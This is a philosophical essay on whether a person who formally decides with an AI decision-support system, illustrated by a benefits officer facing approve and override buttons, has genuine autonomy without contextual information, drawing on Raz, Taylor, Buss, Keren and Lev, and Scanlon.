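# Whether autonomy over AI decisions requires contextual information, and how genuine autonomy differs from faux autonomy

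## What does it mean to have autonomy over a decision?

Autonomy is self-government. An autonomous person directs her actions by her own reasons and values. Philosophers have long debated autonomy in medicine, education and law. It now also comes up when people use decision-support systems, which are software that recommends, scores or ranks options while a person formally decides. That person can usually reject a recommendation, but she may not govern the decision, because she may know very little about what she is accepting or rejecting.

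Suppose a benefits officer in a public agency sees on her screen an applicant's name and an AI system's recommendation to refuse the claim. She can press "approve" to confirm the refusal or "override" to grant the claim. Both buttons work, and nobody pressures her to choose either one. The agency's records will show that an officer decided, even though she has no file, no reasons for the recommendation and no idea how often the system gets such claims wrong.

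When a person presses one of two buttons, one might say the decision is hers because she could have pressed the other and changed the outcome. One might also object that she could just as well have tossed a coin. Both answers have some merit, and seeing how they differ requires using the word "autonomy" carefully.

### One decision and a whole life

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), autonomous people act on considerations and desires that in some sense belong to their authentic selves and are not simply imposed from outside. A person can have autonomy over their life as a whole (global autonomy) but lack it in some part of their life (local autonomy), or the reverse. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, give two invented examples. Ali mostly does as she pleases, but her employer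 keeps giving her projects she dislikes and ignores her requests for others, so she has global autonomy but lacks local autonomy over her work. Bari is poor and isolated, and her family and community expect her to cook, look after relatives and obey her husband. She lacks global autonomy but has some local autonomy, because she has a good deal of latitude in how she does these things.

The question about the benefits officer is local, since she may run her own life well and still make decisions at work without understanding them. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) add a level in between, domain-specific autonomy, which is the capacity for self-governed action within an area of skill, such as diagnosing patients. Assessing benefit claims would be another such area. The three authors do not treat every loss of this autonomy as a harm. The loss may not matter if a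 programmer comes to depend on a coding assistant and produces better code with it than she ever did alone. They are much more concerned about people losing autonomy when making decisions.

Being able to govern oneself also differs from doing it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg found four meanings in the word "autonomy": a capacity for self-government, the actual condition of self-government, a personal ideal, and a right to rule oneself. Rubel and his co-authors give the example of a hostage, who keeps the capacity while captive and will use it again once free. The officer undoubtedly has the capacity. She also has something like the right, at least within her job, because the agency lets her make the final decision on the claim. If she lacks anything, it is the actual condition of governing this decision.

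People can fall short of that condition even when nobody stands in their way. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, describe a person who is free to choose among alternatives but chooses arbitrarily, on a whim, or in blind deference to authority. Such a person uses her freedom without exercising her autonomy. They have in mind someone who could have done better, and suggest that she may lack self-respect. The officer, however, can do little but guess or defer, given what her screen shows her.

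### What theories of autonomy ask for

Theories disagree about what autonomy requires, but four conditions recur. First, the person must be competent, meaning she can reason, plan, control herself and act on her intentions, as most adults can most of the time. Second, her values must be authentic. In John Christman's version, this means that she would not feel alienated from them if she reflected properly on how she came to hold them. Third, she must be independent of other people's control. Coercion and manipulation clearly violate this condition, and Marina Oshana goes further. She argues that even a contented wife who chose subservience lacks autonomy, because she no longer has the power to manage her own affairs. Fourth, the person must have real options.

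Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of that last condition in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). For Raz, an autonomous person is part-author of her own life. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists the three things Raz thought this required: "appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence". Penner writes in *Taking Raz Seriously* that when all three hold, one can reasonably ask a person what she has made of her life.

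Raz's example of a man in a pit shows why adequate options are a separate condition for autonomy. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, supposes that the man fell in by bad luck, so nobody has coerced or tricked him. The man is also of sound mind, but he cannot lead his life on his own terms because circumstances have left him only trivial choices. Adding more trivial choices would not help. On Raz's view, someone who can only choose between eating bland food now and eating it later has no autonomy over her diet.

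Raz admitted that deciding how good a range of options must be is an enormously difficult problem, and he offered a rough test. The options must let a person, over her life, "exercise all the capacities human beings have innate drive to exercise", and must also let her decline to develop any of them. Wall thinks this test is too easy to pass. An Old Order Amish community gives its members ways to move about, use their senses and occupy their minds, but Wall doubts that it gives them an adequate range of choice. The test is also based on drives that all humans share, while what a particular person needs may depend on her own nature and existing commitments. A family farmer whose farm fails may lose the one option that mattered, whatever other options remain. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* rejects as too strong a different claim in *The Morality of Freedom*, that bad options make no difference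 to autonomy's value.

Raz's standard is about lives, so we shouldn't expect it to settle what a benefits officer's screen must show, but it is still relevant. Wall argues that options serve a person's autonomy only if she perceives them as worth pursuing. The officer sees only two labelled buttons and has no way to judge which is better for this applicant. If Wall is right, a bare list of options is not enough for autonomy, and information seems relevant even on an account that puts options first.

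Wall also describes a person who deliberates over several options and picks the one she thinks best, unaware that it was the only one she had. Wall thinks that if she learned the truth, then even though she got what she would have chosen anyway, she would judge that her choice had lacked something, because autonomy depends partly on what she could have done instead. The officer, by contrast, has real options but no information to help her choose between them.

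She also seems to meet all four conditions on a quick reading. She is competent. She wants eligible people to get their money and ineligible people not to, and would stand by that on reflection. No one is coercing her, and both buttons work. So either autonomy does not require information, or one of the four conditions already includes that requirement. Writers on AI mostly assume the second, but they disagree about which condition includes it. Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, puts adequate information under authenticity, because deception and distorted belief make a person's judgements less her own. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, put understanding under competence, which they say enables people to give "informed endorsement" to their own reasons. Buijsman and his co-authors also choose competence,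 but for a narrower reason, because people who cannot tell when a system is failing cannot track whether their decisions serve their values. For Rubel and his co-authors, a severely constrained supply of information takes away a person's independence, even if she can reason perfectly well. This range of views suggests wide agreement that information matters to autonomy, but much less agreement about why.

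### Four kinds of contextual information

The officer is missing contextual information, which here means whatever a person needs beyond the options themselves. In her case, it comes in four kinds.

The facts of the case are the applicant's income, household, rent and health, and which documents have arrived. With these and the agency's rules, the officer could work out for herself whether the applicant qualifies, and the system's recommendation would then be a second opinion.

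Facts about the system matter too. Suppose it treats a missing payslip as a sign of undeclared income. An officer who knew this would check whether a payslip was missing before refusing anyone. Buijsman and his co-authors think that people who work with AI lack, most of all, "failure indicators", signs that a particular output may be unreliable. A radiologist can see when a patient fails to hold their breath during an MRI scan, and will pause it because the images would be inaccurate. AI systems rarely come with similar signs, so their users rely on general claims about reliability. The officer could use a general error rate to judge how far to trust the system over a year of claims, but it would be little help in judging its output for the applicant in front of her.

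She also needs to know the consequences of each option. A refusal might leave the applicant unable to pay this month's rent, or it might only delay payment until an appeal. An override might release the money at once or send the claim to a second officer. If the payment was wrong, the agency might later demand it back. Even if she knew the exact odds of a mistake, she could not decide which mistake to risk without knowing the consequences of each.

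The last kind of information concerns the available alternatives. The agency's rules might allow her to ask for the missing payslip, make a temporary payment or pass the claim to a more experienced colleague, but the screen shows none of these options. She cannot consider an alternative she has never heard of, so not knowing about it affects her decision in much the same way as not having it. Here, the need for information is hard to separate from Raz's requirement of a range of options.

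One kind of information can partly substitute for another. An officer with the complete file and the rules can judge eligibility without knowing anything about the software. If an officer lacked the file but was reliably warned whenever a case was beyond the system's ability, she would have good reason to defer to it in other cases, so her deference would not be blind. But an officer could not learn from either the file or the warnings what happens to an applicant after a refusal.

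The applicant has an interest in much of the same information. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) points out that withholding the explanation of a decision also withholds information about how to affect it. For example, an applicant who is never told about the payslip cannot send it in. But her autonomy over her own life and plans is a separate question from the officer's autonomy over the decision, since the agency could fully inform either one while telling the other nothing. Most of the literature on AI has addressed the applicant's kind of autonomy.

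### "Faux autonomy"

A person has genuine autonomy over a decision when her own judgement settles it. "Faux autonomy" has no agreed definition, and Bengio and his co-authors report no consensus on how to define even autonomy in people's dealings with AI. As a working definition, faux autonomy can mean an arrangement that has the form of a choice but lacks what the person needs to settle the matter by her own judgement.

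This deliberately leaves open what she needs, because a choice can be hollow for reasons unrelated to information. The override button might be connected to nothing, or a supervisor might punish everyone who presses it. *Give Me a Choice* (2024) uses the related term "pseudo-choices" for options that make people feel autonomous but change little of practical importance. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) holds that surface consent is no evidence of autonomy and looks instead at how a person came to decide: whether she had genuine alternatives, had reasons of her own, and could have disagreed. The officer could have disagreed, but it is much harder to say what her reasons were.

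The shorter word "fauxtonomy" has had at least two uses. Axbom (2022), in *Faux-tonomy*, proposed it for software that people wrongly call autonomous. Axbom argues that a program cannot decide that it no longer wants to do its task, and that talk of autonomous machines gives their makers an excuse when the machines do harm. Laitinen and Sahlgren avoid the confusion by using "functional autonomy" for a system that merely operates without outside control, such as a robot vacuum cleaner. *Autonomy's Mirage* (2025) uses "fauxtonomy" for the independence that online platforms promise to gig workers, which is much closer to the officer's predicament.

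How people define autonomy makes a practical difference here. Prunkl compared policy documents on AI and found that they aimed to protect different things under the name "autonomy". Some called for "human decision-making power", which the officer's two buttons arguably provide. Another called for "control over and knowledge about autonomous systems", a standard her screen does not meet.

### Part of autonomy, or only of choosing well?

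Now suppose the system recommends the correct outcome in all but a handful of claims, and the officer approves every recommendation, so almost every applicant gets what the law provides. Is anything still wrong with her position?

Information might be part of autonomy itself, so that an officer who lacks it does not govern the decision, however well it turns out. Or it might matter only for choosing well, so that an officer without it still governs the decision but is badly equipped to make it. *Situating Vulnerability* draws a similar distinction between the accuracy of a person's beliefs and her authorship of the decision, while allowing that the two are closely related.

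Laitinen and Sahlgren take an intermediate view. They compare external resources, including information, to oxygen, because people must breathe to be autonomous but breathing is not part of autonomy. But they also think a sufficient understanding of one's options is part of the capacity for self-government. On their view, it seems, the file in the agency's cabinet is a precondition for the officer's autonomy, while the officer's understanding of the file is part of that autonomy. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* remarks that it would be surprising if no lack of information could undermine autonomy. I agree, but this doesn't settle whether information is a precondition for autonomy or part of it, because a lack of oxygen undermines autonomy too.

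If the officer needs information only to choose well, then a sufficiently accurate system makes up for the officer's ignorance, and the only remaining complaint is about the few claims it gets wrong and who takes the blame for them. But if having that information is part of autonomy, no degree of accuracy makes up for the ignorance, and the agency's record that an officer decided is misleading even when the outcome is right. Philosophers who work on autonomy disagree about whether ignorance alone makes a choice less a person's own.

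## Does acting in ignorance make a choice less one's own?

In *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, the philosopher James Stacey Taylor (2024) rejects the common view that a person is less autonomous with respect to a decision if she makes it because of a false belief, or without knowing something she would have considered relevant. He calls this the Standard View. On his own Revisionary View, neither false belief nor ignorance in itself reduces her autonomy. Both sides agree that autonomy is self-direction, but they disagree about whether someone who is misinformed or uninformed is still directing herself.

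### The case for the Standard View

The best-known statement of the view comes from medical ethics. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp wrote that when a person's understanding of an action rests on relevant false beliefs, "performance of that action is less than fully autonomous". They held that a patient needs to be only substantially autonomous, which takes a substantial but not complete understanding of the treatment. But some gaps matter more than others, and Beauchamp later wrote with James Childress that ignorance of even a single risk can leave a patient without adequate understanding.

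Writing about genetic knowledge, Rosamond Rhodes applied a similar idea to people who would rather not know. Rhodes argued that someone who chooses to stay ignorant of relevant facts leaves the outcome to chance and so follows "a path without autonomy". Taylor notes that Rhodes needn't accept the implausible claim this seems to imply, that nobody can ever autonomously choose not to know something. A woman might autonomously decline a genetic test and still be less autonomous in later decisions she makes without the result.

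In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), a book about autonomy in general, Alfred Mele argues that a person's beliefs can stop her from acting autonomously, because she may be cut off from the information she needs. If a swindler deceives a woman into investing her savings and then takes them all, Mele thinks she did not make the investment autonomously.

Suzy Killmister defended the Standard View in a 2013 article on autonomy and false beliefs, and later addressed the problem within a larger theory. According to Mitchell-Yellin's review of Killmister's 2017 book (both titled *Taking the Measure of Autonomy*), she divides autonomy into four dimensions. One is self-realisation, which includes acting as one intended. A person whose false belief stops her from doing what she intended falls short on this dimension, though she may do well on the others.

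This does not yet explain why a false belief should make a person less self-governing, rather than just worse at governing herself. Sarah Buss offers an explanation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002). Suppose a person thinks that doing one thing will let her avoid doing another, when the two are in fact the same act. She gives herself permission to act only because she misunderstands what the act is. Buss concludes that in an obvious sense she has not authorised what she is actually doing.

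In an example from Tom Dougherty, Candace asks Courtney to store some antique skis. Stalin once owned them, and Courtney is unwilling to store anything that used to belong to a dictator. In one version, Candace knows all this and keeps quiet so that Courtney will agree. In the other, neither woman knows that Stalin owned them. In both versions, the skis' history is what Dougherty calls a deal-breaker, a fact that would have changed the person's decision had she known it. Whether or not Candace tricked her, Courtney authorised herself only to store some harmless old skis, so she did not authorise storing these ones, which had belonged to a dictator.

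Dougherty was writing about consent. *Lies, Control, and Consent* (Bromwich and Millum 2018), a reply to him, reports his thesis that any deception about a sexual encounter invalidates consent if it conceals a deal-breaker. Taylor uses the skis to build an argument about autonomy on behalf of the Standard View. Courtney has the same thoughts and says the same words in both versions. If her autonomy depends only on facts about her, and she lacks it when Candace tricks her, then she must also lack it when Candace is innocent. So it must be her ignorance that takes away her autonomy, and the trick matters only because it keeps her ignorant.

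### Mistaken people who seem to govern themselves

Some people also seem to govern themselves perfectly well while acting on false beliefs. Some members of the Canadian Health Coalition campaign against paying plasma donors because they believe payment would make the supply less safe and leave Canada less able to meet its needs. Taylor, who has written a book criticising bans on payment, thinks they have the facts wrong. But they choose a goal, work out how to reach it and carry out their plan, which looks like self-direction.

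Readers who doubt Taylor's plasma example may find his other one more convincing. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions because they believe the Bible forbids them, while Catholics accept transfusions because they believe it doesn't. At least one group is mistaken. It would be strange to conclude that this makes its members' medical decisions less their own, especially since we can judge both groups' decisions autonomous without knowing which group is mistaken.

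Several leading theories of autonomy support this verdict. For Harry Frankfurt, autonomy depends on whether a person wants to have the desire that moves her and wants that desire to move her. A campaigner can want both, no matter how wrong she is about plasma. John Christman's test depends on how she would reflect on the origins of her desire. It requires her to be minimally rational, but Christman explicitly does not require her beliefs to rest on adequate evidence.

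The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes Gerald Dworkin's requirement for autonomy as procedural independence, meaning that a person must reflect without interference such as manipulation and coercion but may arrive at any values. In an early version of his theory, Dworkin also counted deception and "the withholding of relevant information" as interference. On that account, the sincere campaigner is autonomous, and Courtney's autonomy depends on whether Candace was hiding something. But in 2023 Dworkin called Buss's argument the strongest reason for thinking that a deceived person's decision is not her own, and he noted that it also applies to people who are mistaken without having been deceived.

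It is unclear how much these theories support the Revisionary View. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers' favourite examples of threats to autonomy are brainwashing and addiction. Those are problems with a person's motives, or with how she came to have them, and a theory built to explain them might treat false beliefs as compatible with autonomy simply because its author was not considering such beliefs. *Desires... and Beliefs... of One's Own* makes a related objection to theories based on higher-order desires: they explain when a desire is a person's own but cannot explain, as they should, when a belief is. Mele's work also shows that a theory can focus on a person's reasoning and still place a condition on her beliefs. The encyclopedia groups his theory with Christman's because both emphasise how well a person reasons from her own beliefs and desires, but Mele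 adds a condition about the beliefs themselves.

By contrast, on reasons-responsive accounts of autonomy, a person governs herself only if she can recognise and respond to a wide enough range of the reasons that actually apply to her. Someone badly out of touch with the facts may fail this test even if she is entirely happy with her motives.

### Seamus and the raccoons

Taylor's main argument against the Standard View uses a story he calls "true-ish". Seamus grew up in Scotland and knew North American animals only from Disney cartoons, so he thought raccoons were about the size of chipmunks, three to five inches long. When he first saw ordinary raccoons in America, he was frightened and called the police to report monstrous ones.

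Seamus would not have called if he had known that the raccoons were a normal size, so their size was a deal-breaker. On the Standard View, his autonomy in making the call was therefore compromised. Taylor argues that this cannot be right. Whether Seamus was autonomous is a question of whether he directed himself to make the call, and only facts about him can answer it. His belief that raccoons were tiny is a fact about him. The size of raccoons made that belief false, but it is not a fact about him, so it cannot determine whether he directed himself to call.

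The same argument works for medicine. Two patients could have exactly the same thoughts and take the same advice, but the first gets a drug with a side effect he would never have accepted, and the second gets a drug without it. On the Standard View, the second patient may be fully autonomous and the first not, though only their drugs differ.

This is a serious problem for the argument from the skis, which assumed that Courtney's autonomy depends only on her own attitudes. Those attitudes would be the same if the skis had belonged to a dentist, and nobody thinks she would lack autonomy in that case. So a defender of the Standard View has to give up the assumption, and with it the argument that the innocent version must be like the deceptive one.

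Buss's argument, however, doesn't rely on that assumption. Buss argues that a person authorises an act under a certain understanding of it, and that whether the act fits that understanding depends partly on the world. To rule this out, Taylor needs the stronger claim that nothing outside a person's head can help determine whether she directed herself. But many facts about people depend partly on the world outside their heads. Whether a woman is a widow depends on what happened to her husband, and whether Seamus knows how big raccoons are depends partly on their actual size.

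Taylor thinks that a person's autonomy can depend on some outside facts, such as another person's intentions, but only if those facts make essential reference to the person's own mental states. A physician's plan to deceive her patient meets this condition because it is a plan about what the patient will believe, while the size of raccoons does not meet it. But on the Standard View, the relevant fact is the mismatch between Seamus's belief and the raccoons' actual size, and that fact does refer to his belief. Taylor could answer that the raccoons' size still has nothing to do with Seamus. He would then need to explain why self-direction can depend on other people's minds but not on whether the person has understood what she is doing, and his raccoon example gives no reason for that distinction.

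### Must an autonomous choice be the best one?

Taylor's other objection is that too many facts can be deal-breakers. The skis' past owner can be one, so a deal-breaker need not be a feature of the thing itself. The existence of a better option can therefore be one too. Suppose a woman agrees to date Jill, not knowing that Jack, whom she would have preferred, is also willing. Had she known, she would have turned Jill down. On the Standard View, her ignorance compromises her autonomy in agreeing to date Jill. The view implies the same about a patient who pays for a brand-name drug, unaware that her insurance would have covered a chemically identical generic.

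If acting in ignorance makes a choice less one's own, a person is fully autonomous only when she picks the best option open to her by her own standards. Taylor replies that "autonomy is not a success concept", meaning that people can govern themselves and still choose badly. He grants that the Standard View does not require every risky choice to turn out well. On that view, a patient can autonomously choose surgery that then fails, as long as she judged the odds correctly. But he thinks this condition is still too demanding.

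Buss's argument faces a similar difficulty. Buss points out that besides specific desires, people have very general ones, such as the desire to do what is right or to do only what they have good reason to do. If these general desires count, then in a sense a person has not authorised any action that goes against her reasons. In that sense, a Jehovah's Witness who wants to obey God but is wrong about what God wants has not authorised her own refusal of blood.

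On that reading, hardly anyone would be fully autonomous. *Autonomy Under Epistemic Limitations* (Killmister, 2015) starts from the fact that everyone has false beliefs about the world and about their own feelings. *Autonomy as Practical Understanding* (Hadisi, 2024) argues that a theory of autonomy must count typical human activity as at least somewhat autonomous, because we have a moral duty to treat one another's choices as autonomous unless there is overwhelming evidence that they are not.

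Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, and many others hold that autonomy comes in degrees. A defender of the Standard View could therefore reply that the woman dating Jill is only slightly less autonomous than she might have been. That is easier to accept, but it still seems wrong to treat the problem as a lack of autonomy, since she knows whom she is dating and wants to date her.

A better reply is to count only deal-breakers about what the person is actually doing, not those about what she could have done instead. Taylor himself draws this line when he discusses consent. He says that the woman did consent to date Jill, because ignorance of an alternative does not undo consent to the option chosen. It is hard to see why his opponents can't draw the same line for autonomy.

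The restricted view has a drawback, though. A benefits officer who doesn't know that she could ask an applicant for a missing payslip is ignorant only of an alternative. On the restricted view, this ignorance does not make her decision less autonomous, even though it might matter more to the decision than anything else she doesn't know.

### Three physicians

If false belief does not reduce autonomy, Taylor needs another explanation of why deception does. He finds one by comparing three physicians. In each case, a man with high blood pressure will take only a drug without sexual side effects, but he receives one that commonly causes erectile dysfunction.

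One physician knows about the side effect but, thinking the patient badly needs the treatment, tells him there is no such risk. A second tells him the same thing but sincerely believes it. A third knows about the risk but gives him someone else's list of side effects, which omits this one by accident. She is too lazy to correct the list and doesn't care whether he takes the drug. If he asked her directly, she would tell him the truth, while the first physician would lie again.

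Taylor thinks that only the lying physician takes away her patient's autonomy. That physician decided what the patient would do and lied to make him do it, so the decision was hers. The mistaken physician and the lazy one left the decision to the patient. Taylor concludes that one person usurps another's autonomy only if she intends to control the other's decision and the decision results from her acting on that intention, so knowing that the other person is mistaken is not enough.

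Jovchevski defends a similar idea in the lecture *False Beliefs and the Epistemic Conditions for Autonomy*, agreeing that false beliefs alone don't make an action non-autonomous. Jovchevski argues that an action is non-autonomous if it rests on certain false beliefs that someone else intentionally caused in order to make the person fall short of the ideal of instrumental rationality, which is roughly choosing effective means to one's ends. But Jovchevski rejects the view that autonomy has few or no epistemic conditions, and doesn't think that manipulation always destroys autonomy.

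According to Garnett in *The Autonomous Life*, a person is autonomous to the extent that other people would find it difficult to subject her to their wills. This sounds like Taylor's test of whether anyone did control the decision, but it could give information a larger role. Ignorant people are often easier to control, so on Garnett's account a lack of information might reduce someone's autonomy before anyone takes advantage of it.

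The cases of the three physicians show that deceiving a patient wrongs him in a special way, but they give much weaker support to the claim that ignorance alone does not reduce his autonomy. Someone trapped behind a jammed door is no more free to leave than someone locked in by a jailer, even though nobody intended to trap her. The lazy physician's patient takes a drug that he had expressly said he would not take. He could reasonably complain that he was not in charge of what happened, even if nobody else was either.

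The two sides seem to disagree about what the opposite of autonomy is. Taylor acknowledges that some theorists contrast self-direction with direction by other people, and that others reject this contrast. If the opposite of autonomy is control by someone else, ignorance matters only when somebody exploits it. But ignorance can matter on its own if a person can also lack autonomy because nobody, including herself, is governing her. The word "government" suggests this wider contrast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a person who fails to govern herself to a political leader who holds office but has no real power to decide anything. A country can have such a leader without a foreign power having taken it over.

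### What exactly does a person direct?

Asking what a person must be right about to direct an action helps decide between these views. Hadisi argues that the more a person misrepresents to herself what she is doing, the less control she has over it. In his most extreme example, a man takes a pill with his lunch and hallucinates that he is at home making tea, when he is actually in a park throwing bananas at strangers. He has a goal and thinks he is carrying out a plan, but he has no control over what he is actually doing because his idea of it is completely wrong.

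Most mistakes are smaller. A man typing a paper may not realise that the noise is annoying his wife. He controls the typing, but he isn't annoying her intentionally. Hadisi also discusses Donald Davidson's example of someone who presses hard on a page to make ten carbon copies without knowing whether all ten are coming out. She still knows that she is writing, what she is trying to produce and how, so she has a large degree of control. For Hadisi, a person acts autonomously when she acts from practical understanding of what she is doing, and this also comes in degrees.

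Hadisi's theory depends on the assumption that an intention is a kind of belief or knowledge about what one is doing. He says that he assumes this without defending it, and many philosophers reject it. But he also uses Davidson's much less controversial idea that people do things intentionally under some descriptions and not others. In an example from Mele, Dan mentions a party without knowing that it is a surprise. He intentionally mentions the party but does not intentionally ruin the surprise, even though he does both with the same words.

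The same is true of Seamus. He directed himself to call the police about what he took to be monsters, even though they were raccoons. He also wasted police time on ordinary raccoons, but he did not direct himself to do that. Courtney directed herself to store some skis, but not to store Stalin's. A driver with a bad map steers the car at every turn and so, in one sense, fully controls it, but she isn't driving herself to the station if the road leads somewhere else.

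So directing an attempt depends mostly on facts about the person, but directing an action under the description she cares about also depends on whether the action is what she believes it is. Taylor comes close to saying this when he notes that a bride who gets the required words wrong does not get married, though her attempt to marry was autonomous. He says that, strictly speaking, people are autonomous with respect to their decisions and attempts. Buss was asking whether a person had authorised what she was actually doing. Both can therefore accept that Courtney never directed herself to store Stalin's skis and that nobody else made her decision for her.

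The two views still disagree, though less than their names suggest. When people ask whether someone had autonomy over a decision, they might be asking only about what she attempted, or also about what she ended up doing. I think they usually mean both. People value being in charge of their decisions largely because they want some control over the results, and a person who controls only her attempts has little of that control.

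### Autonomy and consent

Taylor thinks that consent requires more information than autonomy does, so he does not conclude that doctors may leave patients uninformed. In one of his examples, a woman's religion forbids anyone to cut human skin intentionally. She agrees to a biopsy of a growth on her lung, believing that the doctor will put a tube down her throat. The biopsy actually involves an incision, but the doctor doesn't know about her mistake, so he doesn't correct it. Taylor says that she was autonomous in trying to consent, because she directed herself throughout. But when she wakes up and learns what happened, she can rightly say that she never consented to it.

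He explains the difference by what consenting and deciding each involve. Someone who consents to an event has an idea of what she is agreeing to, and her consent depends on the event fitting that idea. Someone who decides is trying to bring something about, and she directs the attempt even if it fails. So a person does not consent to an event if she is unaware of a deal-breaker, whether it concerns the event itself or its relations to other things, such as the skis' connection to Stalin. Being unaware of an alternative does not invalidate her consent, as with Jack and Jill.

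Taylor thinks a person can also give real consent without deciding autonomously. Suppose Jenny lies that Jack is unavailable so that a friend will agree to date Jill. The friend has no false beliefs about Jill, so her consent is real. But Jenny controlled the friend's decision, so it was not autonomous and the consent lacks authority. Taylor therefore wants patients to give autonomous consent, which requires them both to understand the treatment and to be free from this kind of control.

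According to Taylor, Dougherty now thinks that consent is a public act and not only a state of mind, and would say that the woman did consent to the biopsy, despite her mistake. Taylor objects that this confuses whether she consented with whether the doctor was to blame.

The usual reason for informing patients is that it protects their autonomy. If Taylor is right, that reason is mistaken. He suggests that informed consent might instead protect patients' well-being or show respect for them as persons, and leaves open which of these is correct, if either is. But his distinction between autonomy and consent assumes that autonomy concerns only what a person attempts to do. Someone who thinks it also covers what a person actually does will say that the woman did not consent to the cutting of her skin and, for the same reason, lacked autonomy over it.

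### Being wrong and knowing that one doesn't know

Arnon Keren and Ori Lev distinguish two conditions that "ignorance" has covered so far. A person is in error if she believes something false, and in what they call suspending ignorance if she has considered a question and believes neither answer. They argue that error often undermines a person's ability to give valid consent, but suspending ignorance does not. Taylor summarises their view as holding that false beliefs compromise autonomy and ignorance doesn't, which places them between him and the Standard View.

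Their reason is that someone who knows she doesn't know something can take this into account. A patient considering a drug trial may be told that nobody yet knows whether the drug damages the liver. She can then decide whether her hope of getting better justifies accepting that uncertainty. A patient who falsely believes the drug is safe for the liver can't do this, because as far as she knows there is no such risk to weigh. Knowing that she is sometimes wrong about things in general wouldn't help her. Keren and Lev remark that if it did, a lesson in epistemology would be enough to make her consent valid.

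Requiring patients to have full information before they consent would make a great deal of medical research impermissible, because the risks of experimental treatments are often unknown. Keren and Lev's distinction lets them allow this research while still objecting to misleading its participants. They also think a patient's consent can be valid despite a false belief about a treatment she is not choosing, if correcting it would neither change her decision nor give her a reason to reconsider.

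Buss's argument fits this position better than it fits the Standard View. A person who takes a dangerous drug believing it to be safe has not authorised herself to take a dangerous drug, whereas a person who knowingly takes a drug of unknown safety has authorised herself to do so, and her act is what she thinks it is. So the strongest argument for the Standard View supports its claim about false belief much more than its claim about ignorance. A defender of the full view would need a separate argument that a person loses autonomy by knowingly acting in ignorance, such as Rhodes's claim that she is leaving the outcome to chance.

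Keren and Lev leave open the case of someone who has no belief about a question because it has never occurred to her. She isn't in error, but she can't take her ignorance into account, since she isn't aware of it. Their reason for excusing suspended judgement doesn't apply to her, and she seems closer to the person in error.

### Three versions of the benefits officer

These philosophers write mostly about medicine and consent, so applying their views to a benefits officer extends them to a case they were not written for. Suppose one in five of the AI system's recommendations to refuse benefits is wrong, and the officer would never have confirmed one without seeing the file had she known this, which makes the error rate a deal-breaker. She might not know the rate because the vendor hides it, because the vendor never measured it and she assumes it is low, or because the vendor has told her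 it is unknown.

| Is she less autonomous in approving a refusal? | Vendor hides the rate to secure approvals | Vendor never measured it, and she assumes it is low | Vendor tells her it is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard View | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keren and Lev | Yes | Yes | Not for that reason |
| Taylor | Yes | No | No |

Everyone agrees that the officer is less autonomous when the vendor hides the rate, but for different reasons. On the Standard View and for Keren and Lev, the problem is what the officer believes. For Taylor, it is what the vendor intends. Suppose the vendor hid the rate only to avoid bad press and did not care which button officers pressed. The vendor would then resemble the lazy physician, and on Taylor's view the officer would be fully autonomous, despite seeing the same screen and holding the same false belief. Oddly, the agency would have to find out what the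 vendor intended to know whether its officers had governed their own decisions.

It is also unclear what counts as intending to control a decision here. The lying physician wanted a particular man to take a particular drug, but a vendor may only want a high overall approval rate and have no view about any single claim. Enoch makes a similar point about nudges, which are changes to how choices are presented that predictably affect what people choose. Someone who makes a pension plan the default can be fairly sure that more people will save, but cannot predict what any one of them will do. Taylor's test would need further work to cover this kind of influence.

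The disagreement matters most when nobody has measured the error rate, because then nobody has deceived anyone. On Taylor's view, the officer directs herself just as well as Seamus did. But the reply about descriptions applies to her too. She directs herself to confirm refusals she takes to be reliable, but a fifth of the refusals she actually confirms are wrong. If she has never wondered about the error rate, she is in the condition that Keren and Lev leave open.

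When the vendor admits that the rate is unknown, the officer is no longer mistaken about what she is approving. This is an improvement, especially if she can hold the claim or ask for the file. A patient who hears that a drug's risks are unknown can stay out of the trial. But if the officer can only approve or override, she still has to guess, even though she now knows she is guessing. Hadisi borrows a case from Mele and Paul Moser in which Fred has to type in a ten-digit code he doesn't know to stop a nuclear reactor from exploding. He types the first ten digits that come to mind, knowing they are very unlikely to be right, and they happen to be correct. Nobody deceived Fred, and he wasn't mistaken about what he was doing, but he didn't use his judgement to pick the code.

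Taylor's point about consent may also apply to the officer, though he does not discuss a case like hers. She approves a refusal on the understanding that the applicant does not qualify, although she isn't consenting to something that will happen to her. If approval works like consent, even on the Revisionary View she may have autonomously tried to approve a correct refusal without having approved the one the agency carries out in her name.

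## What is a choice worth to someone who lacks the information to use it?

Philosophers who disagree about whether ignorance makes a choice less one's own can still agree that it makes the choice less useful. A diner who can't read the menu might be making her own choice when she points at the third line, but still get a dish she hates. How much her ignorance harms her depends on why she wanted to choose.

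### Three reasons to want a choice

In *The Significance of Choice* (1986), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguishes three reasons for wanting an outcome to depend on one's own choice. The first is instrumental, or predictive. Diners usually order their own food because their choices are a good guide to what they will enjoy. The second is demonstrative. A husband might want to pick an anniversary present himself, even though his wife would choose a better one, because his choice shows his feelings and his attention to what she likes. The third is symbolic. When people normally make a choice for themselves, denying it to someone suggests that she isn't competent to make it. *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (Scanlon 2013) gives the example of teenagers who feel humiliated when their mothers insist on choosing their clothes.

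A lack of information reduces the instrumental value of a choice most. Scanlon points out that this value depends on the conditions in which a person chooses and on how well other ways of deciding would work. A diner who can't read a Chinese menu may get a better meal by letting a friend order. Similarly, the benefits officer's choice has instrumental value only if the decisions she makes with the AI system are better than those the system would make alone, and she has no file that would help her improve on the system's decisions.

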